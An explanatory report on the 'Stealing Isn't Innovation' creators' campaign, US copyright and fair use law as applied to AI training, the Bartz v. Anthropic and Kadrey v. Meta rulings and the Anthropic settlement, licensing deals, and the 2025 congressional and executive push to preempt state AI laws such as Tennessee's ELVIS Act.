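# What the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign asked for, and the US fight over state AI laws

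## Copyright, AI training and federal preemption explained

"Stealing Isn't Innovation" is an American advocacy campaign against training AI on creative work without the creators' permission. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' and media organisations, launched it on 22 January 2026 with the support of nearly 800 creators, according to the radio station WSTW. It called for licensing, healthy copyright enforcement and a right for creators to keep their work out of generative AI training. Six weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, a possible source of the protection creators wanted. The two disputes overlap less than they seem to because of copyright law.

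### Where the copying happens

A generative model produces new text, images, sound or video. Its developer builds it by running a huge number of existing works, called the training data, through a neural network. The network is in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of works, the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the outputs. Training involves copyright because a computer must copy a book or song before processing it, and the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner.

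The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the copies made at each stage of AI training. Developers make the first copies while collecting data, when they download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and cut them into filtered subsets. Few commenters disputed that this involves the copyright owner's right of reproduction. Deleting the files afterwards does not change that. Many developers keep the files for later projects, which raises a separate question because they may use them for purposes other than training.

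Training makes more copies. The developer loads the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches, each of which is a temporary copy. Whether a temporary copy counts as a copy under copyright law depends on how long it lasts. One appeals court found that fragments of television programming held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds were too brief to count, while another found that software did count when it stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to look at it.

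People disagree most about the finished weights. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, told the Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, against some 80,000 gigabytes of training images, and that no compression could fit the images into the weights. The weights can't hold all the images, but they can hold some. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" as a prompt, an image model returned a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data. The Office concluded that copying the weights can infringe only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression. On that view, someone who only downloads such a model could also be liable.

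An AI output that nearly duplicates a film still or news story probably infringes copyright. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) says that a new song in a singer's style and simulated voice might not infringe any copyright, because it copies no particular song. Some products also fetch articles to answer a user's question and copy them into the model's working text, which especially worries news publishers.

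The word "stealing" covers all of these acts, but a court has to analyze each one separately. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered an Andy Warhol print made from a photograph of the musician Prince. It judged only the later licensing of the print to a magazine, not Warhol's creation of it decades earlier. By the same logic, an AI company could win on training but lose on how it obtained the files or on its product's output.

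### The four fair use factors

A company that has copied without a licence can still defend itself by showing fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The burden of proof is on the company. Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act, and judges weigh them together, case by case:

1. Why the defendant copied. It helps to have a purpose different from the original's, which lawyers call a "transformative" use. A commercial purpose hurts.
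2. What kind of work it was. Copying a novel or a song is harder to justify than copying something factual, and unpublished work gets extra protection.
3. How much the defendant took. Taking the whole work usually counts against fair use, though less so if the new purpose requires all of it and the public sees little of it.
4. What the copying does to the market for the original. The Supreme Court has called this factor the most important.

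Creators and AI companies disagree most about the fourth factor. The simplest harm is lost sales, when readers get the book from the model instead of buying it. Lost licence fees are harder to establish, because the owner has lost a fee only if the law required one. A third theory, market dilution, holds that AI output harms the market for the works it learned from by flooding it with competitors, even if none of them is a copy. The Copyright Office endorsed the theory while admitting that this was "uncharted territory", and some scholars reject it. Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, reduce the whole inquiry to whether the new use serves a different purpose or usurps the original's market by reproducing its protected expression. Dilution fits badly into that summary because the competing works reproduce nothing protected, which is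 why so much depends on whether judges accept the theory.

The Copyright Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the question was still open in the federal courts in late November 2026. Copyright owners had filed more than 150 suits against AI companies, according to one survey that the Congressional Research Service cites.

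### Three default rules

Much of the argument over training comes down to what happens when an owner says nothing.

| Default rule | Owner does nothing | Owner objects |
|---|---|---|
| A licence is always needed | No training on the work | No training on the work |
| Use is allowed unless the owner opts out | Training may go ahead | No training on the work |
| Use is allowed, with no opt-out | Training may go ahead | Training may go ahead |

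The campaign wants the rule in the top row, under which every use needs a licence. In IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026), a defender of the campaign described its core principle as licensing between willing parties. The campaign's launch text, printed in *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026) in the musicians' union magazine Allegro, also demands a right to "opt out", which can confuse readers who know the phrase from Europe. Opting out under the top-row rule just means declining to sell a licence, while under the middle-row rule it is the only protection an owner has. EU law has a middle-row rule for general text and data mining, and British artists protested when their government proposed one, as RouteNote's *Hundreds of US creators back “Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign against AI firms* reports.

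American law has no opt-out system. Copying needs a licence unless it is fair use, and if it is, the owner's objection makes no difference. A complete win for AI companies in court would therefore leave creators with less control than the opt-out that British artists were protesting against.

The practical objection to a licence-first rule (the top row) is scale. Developers need enormous numbers of works, many owners are hard to find, and developers can't use a work if its owner doesn't reply. The venture capital firm a16z told the Copyright Office that the cost of copyright liability would kill or significantly hamper the development of AI models. Under an opt-out rule, owners have to find out that someone is training on their work and then find a way to refuse. Congress could also impose a compulsory licence, under which owners get paid but cannot refuse. The Office had reservations about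 both alternatives and recommended letting the voluntary licensing market develop. It pointed out that some developers had already trained systems entirely on licensed or public domain works, which shows that licensing can work for some models, though hardly for the largest ones.

### What can displace a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explains that the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution forbids state laws that conflict with the Constitution or with an Act of Congress, and that a White House directive does not change this. Congress can displace state law expressly, by saying so in an Act, or by implication, and courts decide whether a particular state law conflicts with the federal one. Either way, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Congress must have acted or authorised the preempting action.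 Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, within the powers Congress gave them.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and does not preempt state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, noted that Trump's order told officials to sue states, withhold grants and prepare proposals for Congress, but did not purport to preempt state laws itself. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, wrote in a post quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* that "an executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," though he added that Congress theoretically could.

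Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025, once by a Senate vote of 99 to 1, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would preempt state laws by statute for three years, but it has no legal force until both chambers pass it. States kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that same month.

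### The interstate commerce argument

Without a statute, the administration relied on the Constitution. When the attorney general set up a task force to sue states, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), the first ground listed was that state AI laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that a state may not unduly burden such commerce even where Congress has passed nothing, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the AI investor a16z, argues for applying it to state AI laws. The intuition is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule for all fifty.

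The case law gives this argument less support. As Bullock reads *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it purposefully discriminates against out-of-state business. Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the Arizona rule in *Pike*, which required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, had no safety purpose. Bullock doubts that a federal judge would overrule a legislature's view that an AI safety law's benefits outweigh its burdens. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, likewise told Vermont legislators the day after the creators' campaign began that the commerce claim would probably fail.

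The industry has one better precedent. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), from the American Innovators Network, relies on a 2025 case in which the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales that took place wholly outside the state. The court held that such a law is invalid even if it has no discriminatory aim. Under that ruling, a state law that set the price of training data for a model built elsewhere would be vulnerable, while one that required developers to publish a description of their data would be much safer.

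The Justice Department has relied on the interstate commerce argument less than the task force memo suggested it would. Elon Musk's company xAI included a commerce claim when it sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026. The department joined the suit two weeks later, but its complaint did not mention interstate effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

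### Section 301 of the Copyright Act

States used to run their own copyright protection alongside the federal system. Congress replaced the two with one federal system in the 1976 Copyright Act. Section 301 of the Act, in force since 1 January 1978, provides that where a work falls within copyright's subject matter, "no person is entitled to any such right or equivalent right" under state law (U.S. Code, 2018). The Department of Justice's *1844. Copyright Law -- Preemption Of State Law* sets out a two-part test for prosecutors. Federal law preempts a state right if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right is equivalent to one of the exclusive rights it gives copyright owners.

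A California law requiring every AI company to buy a licence before training on a novel would almost certainly be preempted. Novels are copyright's central subject matter, and a right to stop people copying them without paying is equivalent to the federal reproduction right. A state right to opt out of training would almost certainly fail too, because it is also a right to forbid copying. The state could not use criminal law either, since the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit has held that section 301 rules out state prosecutions for copyright infringement. Section 301 also covers works that federal law leaves unprotected, such as those in the public domain, so states cannot fill gaps that Congress left. If the federal courts decide that training is fair use, state legislatures will have very little room to restore the rights creators lost.

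States can still create rights that differ in kind from copyright. Courts look for an "extra element" that makes a state claim qualitatively different from a copyright claim (Soocher, 2021, *How NY Courts Find Copyright Preemption of State Law Claims*), and they typically find one in breach of contract. An author whose publishing contract forbids AI training can therefore usually sue the publisher under state law, but cannot enforce the contract against a developer who never signed it.

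Disclosure is a more promising subject for legislation. A duty to tell the public what went into a model looks quite different from copyright because it gives nobody a right to stop the copying. California has such a law, AB 2013. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, and a district court refused a preliminary injunction. The company's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block described the case in spring 2026.

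Voice and likeness are the other area where states have room to legislate, because a voice is not a fixed work of authorship. Many states already give people a right of publicity, meaning control over the commercial use of their identity. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of March 2024 extended that right and aimed liability at companies whose tools produce digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. However, Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* lists the act among the state laws that might still be open to challenge under the commerce argument.

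The fight over state AI laws mostly does not affect the campaign's main demands, because licensing, copyright enforcement and a right to refuse training are federal questions whether or not those laws survive. A ban on state AI laws would leave creators' existing copyright claims unchanged. It would hurt them on disclosure, because they might have less information about whether a developer used their work, and owners who cannot find that out have trouble suing. Representative Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania, who introduced a federal bill on access to training records, has said that creators now have "no path" to that knowledge.

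## US court rulings, settlements and licences in 2025

By the time the campaign launched in January 2026, two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled on whether training a chatbot on books was fair use, and both had sided with the AI company on that point. Authors still obtained a $1.5 billion settlement from one of the companies because it had taken books from pirate websites.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

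Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Later the company grew uneasy about training on pirated books and hired a former head of partnerships from Google's book-scanning project. He sent publishers an email or two about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the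 paper away.

Alsup counted three uses of the books here and judged each one separately.

Alsup held that training was fair use, and called it "exceedingly transformative". The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of text to write new text. He assumed that they had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, but this did not change his conclusion, because software between the model and the user filtered the output. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their work. He compared the process to a person reading widely and then writing, who may have to pay for a book but does not have to pay again each time they remember it.

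Scanning the printed books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each copy and destroyed it after scanning it, so the number of copies did not increase.

Alsup ruled differently on the pirated files, which Anthropic planned to keep forever, including books it had decided not to train on. He held that building a permanent, general-purpose library was a separate use, that each pirated copy displaced a sale, and that all four fair use factors weighed against the company. He also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it, though he did not need to decide that. He refused to excuse the pirated library and ordered a trial on it.

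Alsup wrote that Anthropic had preferred to "steal" books rather than go through the slog of acquiring them lawfully, but he applied the campaign's word only to the pirated copies. Under his ruling, a developer could buy one used copy of every book, scan it and train on it without paying the authors anything. The ruling therefore gives weak legal support to the campaign, which wants every developer to take a licence.

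### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, but he thought these authors had made the wrong arguments.

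They first argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even with prompts designed to extract text, neither side's expert got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. Their main argument was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular. A copier who relies on fair use has by definition not paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would win this point in every case.

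Chhabria thought market dilution was the argument that could win. In older fair use cases, a court usually compared one original with one later work, and the indirect competition between them was too small to matter. A language model, however, can produce millions of competing works in a tiny fraction of the time people would need. He expected readers to keep buying Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but thought lesser-known biographies of Johnson might lose sales. He thought news, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels looked vulnerable, and unknown authors more so than famous ones. AI-generated books might not affect Agatha Christie's sales, but they could prevent the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing.

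The thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales after the company released Llama 3. Chhabria found no evidence that Llama could write whole books, that those books would compete with the ones in the case, or that sales would suffer.

Chhabria also wanted to know how much worse the harm was than it would have been if developers could not copy the books. This may be the hardest point to prove. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text might also flood the market for romance novels, and dilution counts against a developer only to the extent that the copyrighted books made it worse. Chhabria presumed that they usually would, since models write better after training on more good books, but the authors offered no measurement of the effect.

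The ruling therefore settled the training claims of thirteen people. Chhabria's remarks about other cases were not necessary to the result, so no other judge has to follow them. The website Silicon Canals points out that Alsup's ruling is not binding outside his own case either.

### Where the two judges disagree

| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Is training a language model transformative? | Yes | Yes |
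| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count as harm? | No | Yes, and it may often decide the case |
| How should a court judge downloads from pirate libraries? | As a separate use, at least where the company keeps a general library | In light of the final purpose, which for Meta was training |

Alsup assumed that AI would lead to an explosion of competing books but held that this was irrelevant. He wrote that the authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition. Chhabria quoted the schoolchildren comparison and called it "inapt", because a single person can use a model to turn out countless books. He also did not regard this as ordinary competition, since the model writes well partly because it learned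 from the authors' own expression.

Chhabria's argument about scale is the stronger one, but he has less support from precedent. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it knew of no fair use case that had measured market harm so broadly. Chhabria acknowledged that no earlier case settled the question, but argued that no earlier technology had been able to flood a market like this.

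*Copywrong*, by the law firm MBHB, traces the different outcomes to piracy: Alsup distinguished pirated books from lawfully obtained ones and Chhabria did not. That difference partly reflects the facts, since Anthropic kept a permanent library for any purpose that might come up, while the evidence showed that Meta had downloaded its books for training. But the judges also differ on the law. Chhabria thought that calling a download piracy assumed the answer, because a fair use defence is meant to settle whether the copying was unlawful. He cited Alsup's order as contrary to his own view. He accepted that such downloads could count against a company if they helped the pirate sites, for instance by bringing in advertising money. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had passed on pieces of the books to other users while downloading them.

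The judges also agreed on a point that was at least as important for the campaign. Both held that authors have no legal right to the market for licensing their books as training data, at least where the training is transformative. On that view, even a thriving licence market would not help an author in court.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the Copyright Office

Copyright owners had won one ruling on AI training earlier in 2025. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence for using its material to train a rival research tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, rejected Ross's fair use defence.

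The ruling was a weak precedent against chatbots. According to Alsup's order, Ross used a system for finding court opinions to train a competing one, a use that was not transformative, and Bibas stressed twice that the tool was not generative AI. Alsup thought a tool that learned from legal texts to write new ones was a closer comparison. Ross's appeal was on the docket of the Third Circuit federal appeals court by April 2025.

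The campaign had firmer support in the Copyright Office's report on training, which came out on 9 May 2025, almost seven weeks before *Kadrey*. The Office reasoned that dilution counts because the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market. It gave romance novels as an example, as Chhabria later did, and also music streaming. Streaming services pay musicians out of a shared pool, so AI songs can reduce everyone's royalties even if nobody stops listening to human ones. Prosecutors had charged a man who they said earned more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs.

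The Office also viewed lost licence fees differently from how both judges later would. It thought unlicensed use should count against the developer if owners can license their works for training, or probably soon will. If the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, there is no market to harm, which may count in the developer's favour. Under this approach, each new licensing deal strengthens the legal case for requiring licences.

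The report's standing was uncertain from the start. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) recounts that President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, less than a day before the report appeared, and the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after. The Office had labelled the report a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one in the near future. None had appeared by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). Courts may find the report's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

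### The Anthropic settlement

A trial over the pirated library would have exposed Anthropic to statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim for each infringed work without proving any loss. They start at $750, or $200 if the infringer acted innocently, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Alsup had already written that Anthropic knew its sources were pirated, so the company could not count on an award near the minimum.

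It agreed to settle in August 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion and the number of eligible works at 482,460. Multiplying the statutory sums by that number shows what was at stake:

| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (minimum, innocent infringement) | $96 million |
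| $750 (minimum, ordinary infringement) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement, before costs) | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum, wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

The maximum is about 70 times Claude's annual revenue, which Alsup reported as just over $1 billion. No court was likely to award it, and judges have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a large class are constitutional. But a one-in-fifty chance of losing $72.4 billion has an expected cost about equal to the settlement. This is why developers fear copyright enforcement far more than the price of the books would suggest. The authors had reasons to settle too. A jury might have ruled against them, appeals could have taken years, and Anthropic had already asked the appeals court to review Alsup's decision to let them sue as a class.

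The owners of each book will get about $3,109 or somewhat less. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, though they first asked for $300 million, and allowed about $21 million for expenses. That leaves roughly $2,855 for each listed work, before interest. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026, and if only those works share the money, the figure rises to about $3,130. Authors often have to split the money with their publishers.

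To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner also had to have registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Registration mattered because the class was limited to books whose owners could seek statutory damages, which depend on timely registration. The final list contains about one work for every fifteen of the more than seven million files Anthropic downloaded, partly because those files included several copies of some titles. Several Italian publishers were among those who unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the list. Owners of unlisted books can still sue, but an owner who never registered would generally have to prove an actual loss, which for one pirated copy might be the price of a book.

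The settlement gave Anthropic no permission for future training. The copyright owners gave up their claims over past downloading and training, but not over Claude's output or anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It also stated that no part of the two big pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Some objectors wanted licensing schemes, credit for sources or the deletion of models, but the judge said the settlement could not provide these. The campaign could fairly cite the case as proof that enforcement works against piracy, but the case did not establish whether owners have a right to refuse training.

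Much of the Anthropic settlement process was unfinished when the campaign began. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025), and Silicon Canals says that Anthropic paid a first instalment of $300 million that October. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín granted final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that objectors have since filed several appeals. Owners of 1,802 works opted out by the deadline, and some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing, according to Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement*.

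### The licensing deals

Some AI companies were already paying for training data, which also supported the campaign's case by suggesting that the rest could do so too. The U.S. Copyright Office collected examples up to May 2025, eight months before the campaign's launch.

News organisations had signed the largest number of publicly known deals. The Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to let OpenAI train on part of its text archive. Condé Nast, the publisher of *The New Yorker* and *Vogue*, signed a deal in August 2024 that put its articles into OpenAI's products, with credit to the source. The Office's list gives no price for either deal.

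The film studio Lionsgate made an agreement with the AI video company Runway for a model that only Lionsgate and its designees could use. The deal is more like commissioning a private tool than selling training data on an open market. The list has no price for this deal either.

Music publishers told the Office that they were already licensing songs for training by the end of 2023 and had the systems to license many more. A few large companies control much of recorded music and have long experience of licensing in bulk. Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies models built without unlicensed work, had certified more music models than any other kind. The Office's account includes little about what musicians earn from such licences, which is a separate dispute.

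The image library Shutterstock made $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. Its chief executive said many of the buyers wanted legally obtained, well-described images. The academic publisher Wiley expected to earn $44 million from AI deals and confirmed that its authors could not opt out.

Wiley's deals show that a thriving licence market would meet the campaign's demand for licensing without meeting its demand that individual creators have the right to refuse. A publisher that holds the necessary rights can grant a developer a valid licence to a book against its author's wishes.

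### Can licensing reach small rights holders?

The campaign infers from deals like these that a market for training data works. The deals do not resolve the objection about scale, because they cover large catalogues with a single owner, while developers also train on works by millions of people who have no agent or publisher and do not want to negotiate.

Both sides can find support in *Kadrey*. Chhabria called it "nonsense" that ruling against Meta would stop the development of AI. He reasoned that if books are as valuable as Meta claimed, developers will find a way to pay for them, and publishers will acquire whatever rights they need to sell licences in bulk. But he also recounted Meta's attempt to license books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta then found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights for AI training,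 and that no organisation could license those rights collectively. Some publishers never replied, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to use a pirate library.

Small owners are a problem for licensing because even a large sum leaves little for each work. Dividing $100 million among as many books as the Anthropic settlement covers gives about $207 a book. Dividing it among seven million works gives about $14 each, which would not pay for an hour of negotiation. The investor a16z told the Copyright Office that any system paying individuals more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, feared a "worst of both worlds" in which licences are too expensive for all but the largest developers and still bring creators almost nothing.

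Copyright owners replied that the scale of infringement does not excuse it. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, pointed out that AI companies spend billions on computing power and asked why authors' work should be free. This is a good argument about fairness, but it does not explain how a developer would find and pay every copyright owner.

The Anthropic settlement is better evidence on that question than most of the deals, because the administrator had to find the owners of nearly half a million books. According to the approval order, the administrator used writers' groups, more than 170 publishers and commercial book databases, and sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants connected with 99.98 percent of the listed works. Administration was estimated to cost about $15 million, or $31 a work, which is small compared with a payment of $3,000 a book but more than twice a payment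 of $14.

The job was easier than ordinary licensing would be for two reasons. Every book on the list had a registration and a catalogue number, which blog posts and amateur photographs lack. Nobody had to negotiate with each owner separately, because a single agreement covered every owner who did not opt out, and the owners of only 1,802 works opted out in time. Under a licence-first rule, an owner who did not reply would be treated as having refused.

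Collective licensing, in which one body licenses works for many owners and divides the money among them, could lower the cost for professional creators. Songwriters have relied on it for about a century. By 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses written works, had begun offering a collective AI licence, though only for companies' internal use. Collective licensing would do little for product reviews, forum posts and family photographs, whose creators never expected payment and do not belong to a collecting body.

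It is also hard to tell how many existing deals would continue if AI companies clearly won in court. Developers signed them while facing lawsuits and without knowing whether training was fair use. If courts ruled firmly that it is, developers would still pay for fresh news, private archives and well-labelled images, which they cannot simply copy from the web. They would have little reason to license a novel they could buy second-hand.

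The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that licensing was realistic for stock photographs, national news, major record labels and film studios, but uncertain for much else. It also took the view that lost fees count only where a market exists or is likely to develop. Together, these positions are awkward for a campaign that speaks for individual artists, because the strongest claims would belong to large companies that already sell licences, and developers would have their best defence against the people who are hardest to find and pay.

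## The 2025 push to block state AI laws

In June 2025, the US Senate considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban would not have changed federal copyright law, but creators' groups opposed it because it threatened state laws on voice cloning and the disclosure of training data. It failed in Congress in July and again in December, and President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws.

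### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium on enforcing state AI laws began as a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the centre of Trump's agenda. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Sullivan points out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025) that the provision was in a section about modernising federal computers. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025.

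The ban was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. His first version would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). His second applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted it.

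Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the larger fund was at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the Commerce Department could withdraw broadband money it had already committed and attach the AI condition when it committed the money again. Cruz said the condition was narrower. The dispute mattered because a state that cared about its AI laws could afford to turn down $10 million, an equal share of the $500 million, but few states could have given up their share of the $42 billion.

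### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The leading Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed a law against voice cloning the year before, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. Tennessee had protected people's names and likenesses for decades, but not their voices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. A simulated voice counts if listeners can readily identify it with a particular person. Someone can sue anyone who, without permission:

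- knowingly uses their voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising;
- publishes, performs or distributes their voice or likeness, knowing that they did not authorise it;
- distributes software or another tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, again knowing that the person did not authorise it.

A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. The right lasts for ten years after the singer's death, and then until two years pass without commercial use. Keeping recordings on sale counts as use, so the estate of a singer who stays popular could hold the right indefinitely. The Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them.

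The rule on tools clearly covers an app built to clone one star. It may not cover a general song generator that can imitate thousands of singers, since imitating any one singer is not its primary purpose, although anyone who knowingly released a fake song made with it could still be liable. The Act does not regulate training, so a developer could train on a singer's whole catalogue without breaking it, provided the output did not sound like the singer. The Human Artistry Campaign welcomed the Act when the governor signed it, according to RAMP's *ELVIS Act Signed Into Law*, but the Act does little to meet the campaign's later demand that developers license what they train on.

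### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported that Cruz maintained his text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way". His claim had some basis, because the moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, the ELVIS Act never mentions AI, and its rules on advertising and publishing would apply to a human impersonator as well as a machine. The Act's rule on tools is harder to describe as general.

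Blackburn wanted the exemption spelled out, and on 29 June the two senators announced a deal. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed the kinds of law that would be exempt, including those on online child safety, publicity rights and protecting a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn said in a statement to Axios (2025) that she was pleased Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

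The exemption covered a listed law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that this condition probably undid the protection Blackburn had negotiated. AI companies bear almost the whole burden of the ELVIS Act, so a court could easily call that burden disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement under a state law could sue to block it.

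The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the deal, interpreted the same words the opposite way. It argued that general laws had been exempt all along and that the new wording only made this clearer. It considered states more likely to abuse the exemption by passing AI rules under other names. Arnold and Bullock's reading is better for a law like Tennessee's, because legislators passed it in response to voice cloning. Even if R Street's view had eventually won in court, singers would have spent part of the five years waiting to learn whether they could enforce their rights.

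The deal offered nothing on training data. Cantwell listed California's disclosure law among those that states could no longer enforce, because it regulates AI developers directly (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*). Songwriters of North America complained that creators would lack adequate recourse when AI exploited their "work or likeness" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

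The deal collapsed during the overnight voting session that followed. Some Republicans valued their states' AI laws, and some worried about the broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). The law firm blog Inside Privacy counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Blackburn abandoned the agreement and, with Cantwell's support, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Senators agreed by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

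Preemption had more support than the margin suggests. The House had passed a ten-year ban, and two days before the vote Blackburn had agreed to a five-year ban. Once the deal failed, its supporters had little reason to cast a losing vote for it. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July, and Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for technology, promised to keep working on preemption.

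### Why creators opposed preemption

The creators' main statement was *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter the Human Artistry Campaign sent to the Senate's two party leaders the day after the House vote. Its more than 30 signatories included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the American Federation of Musicians.

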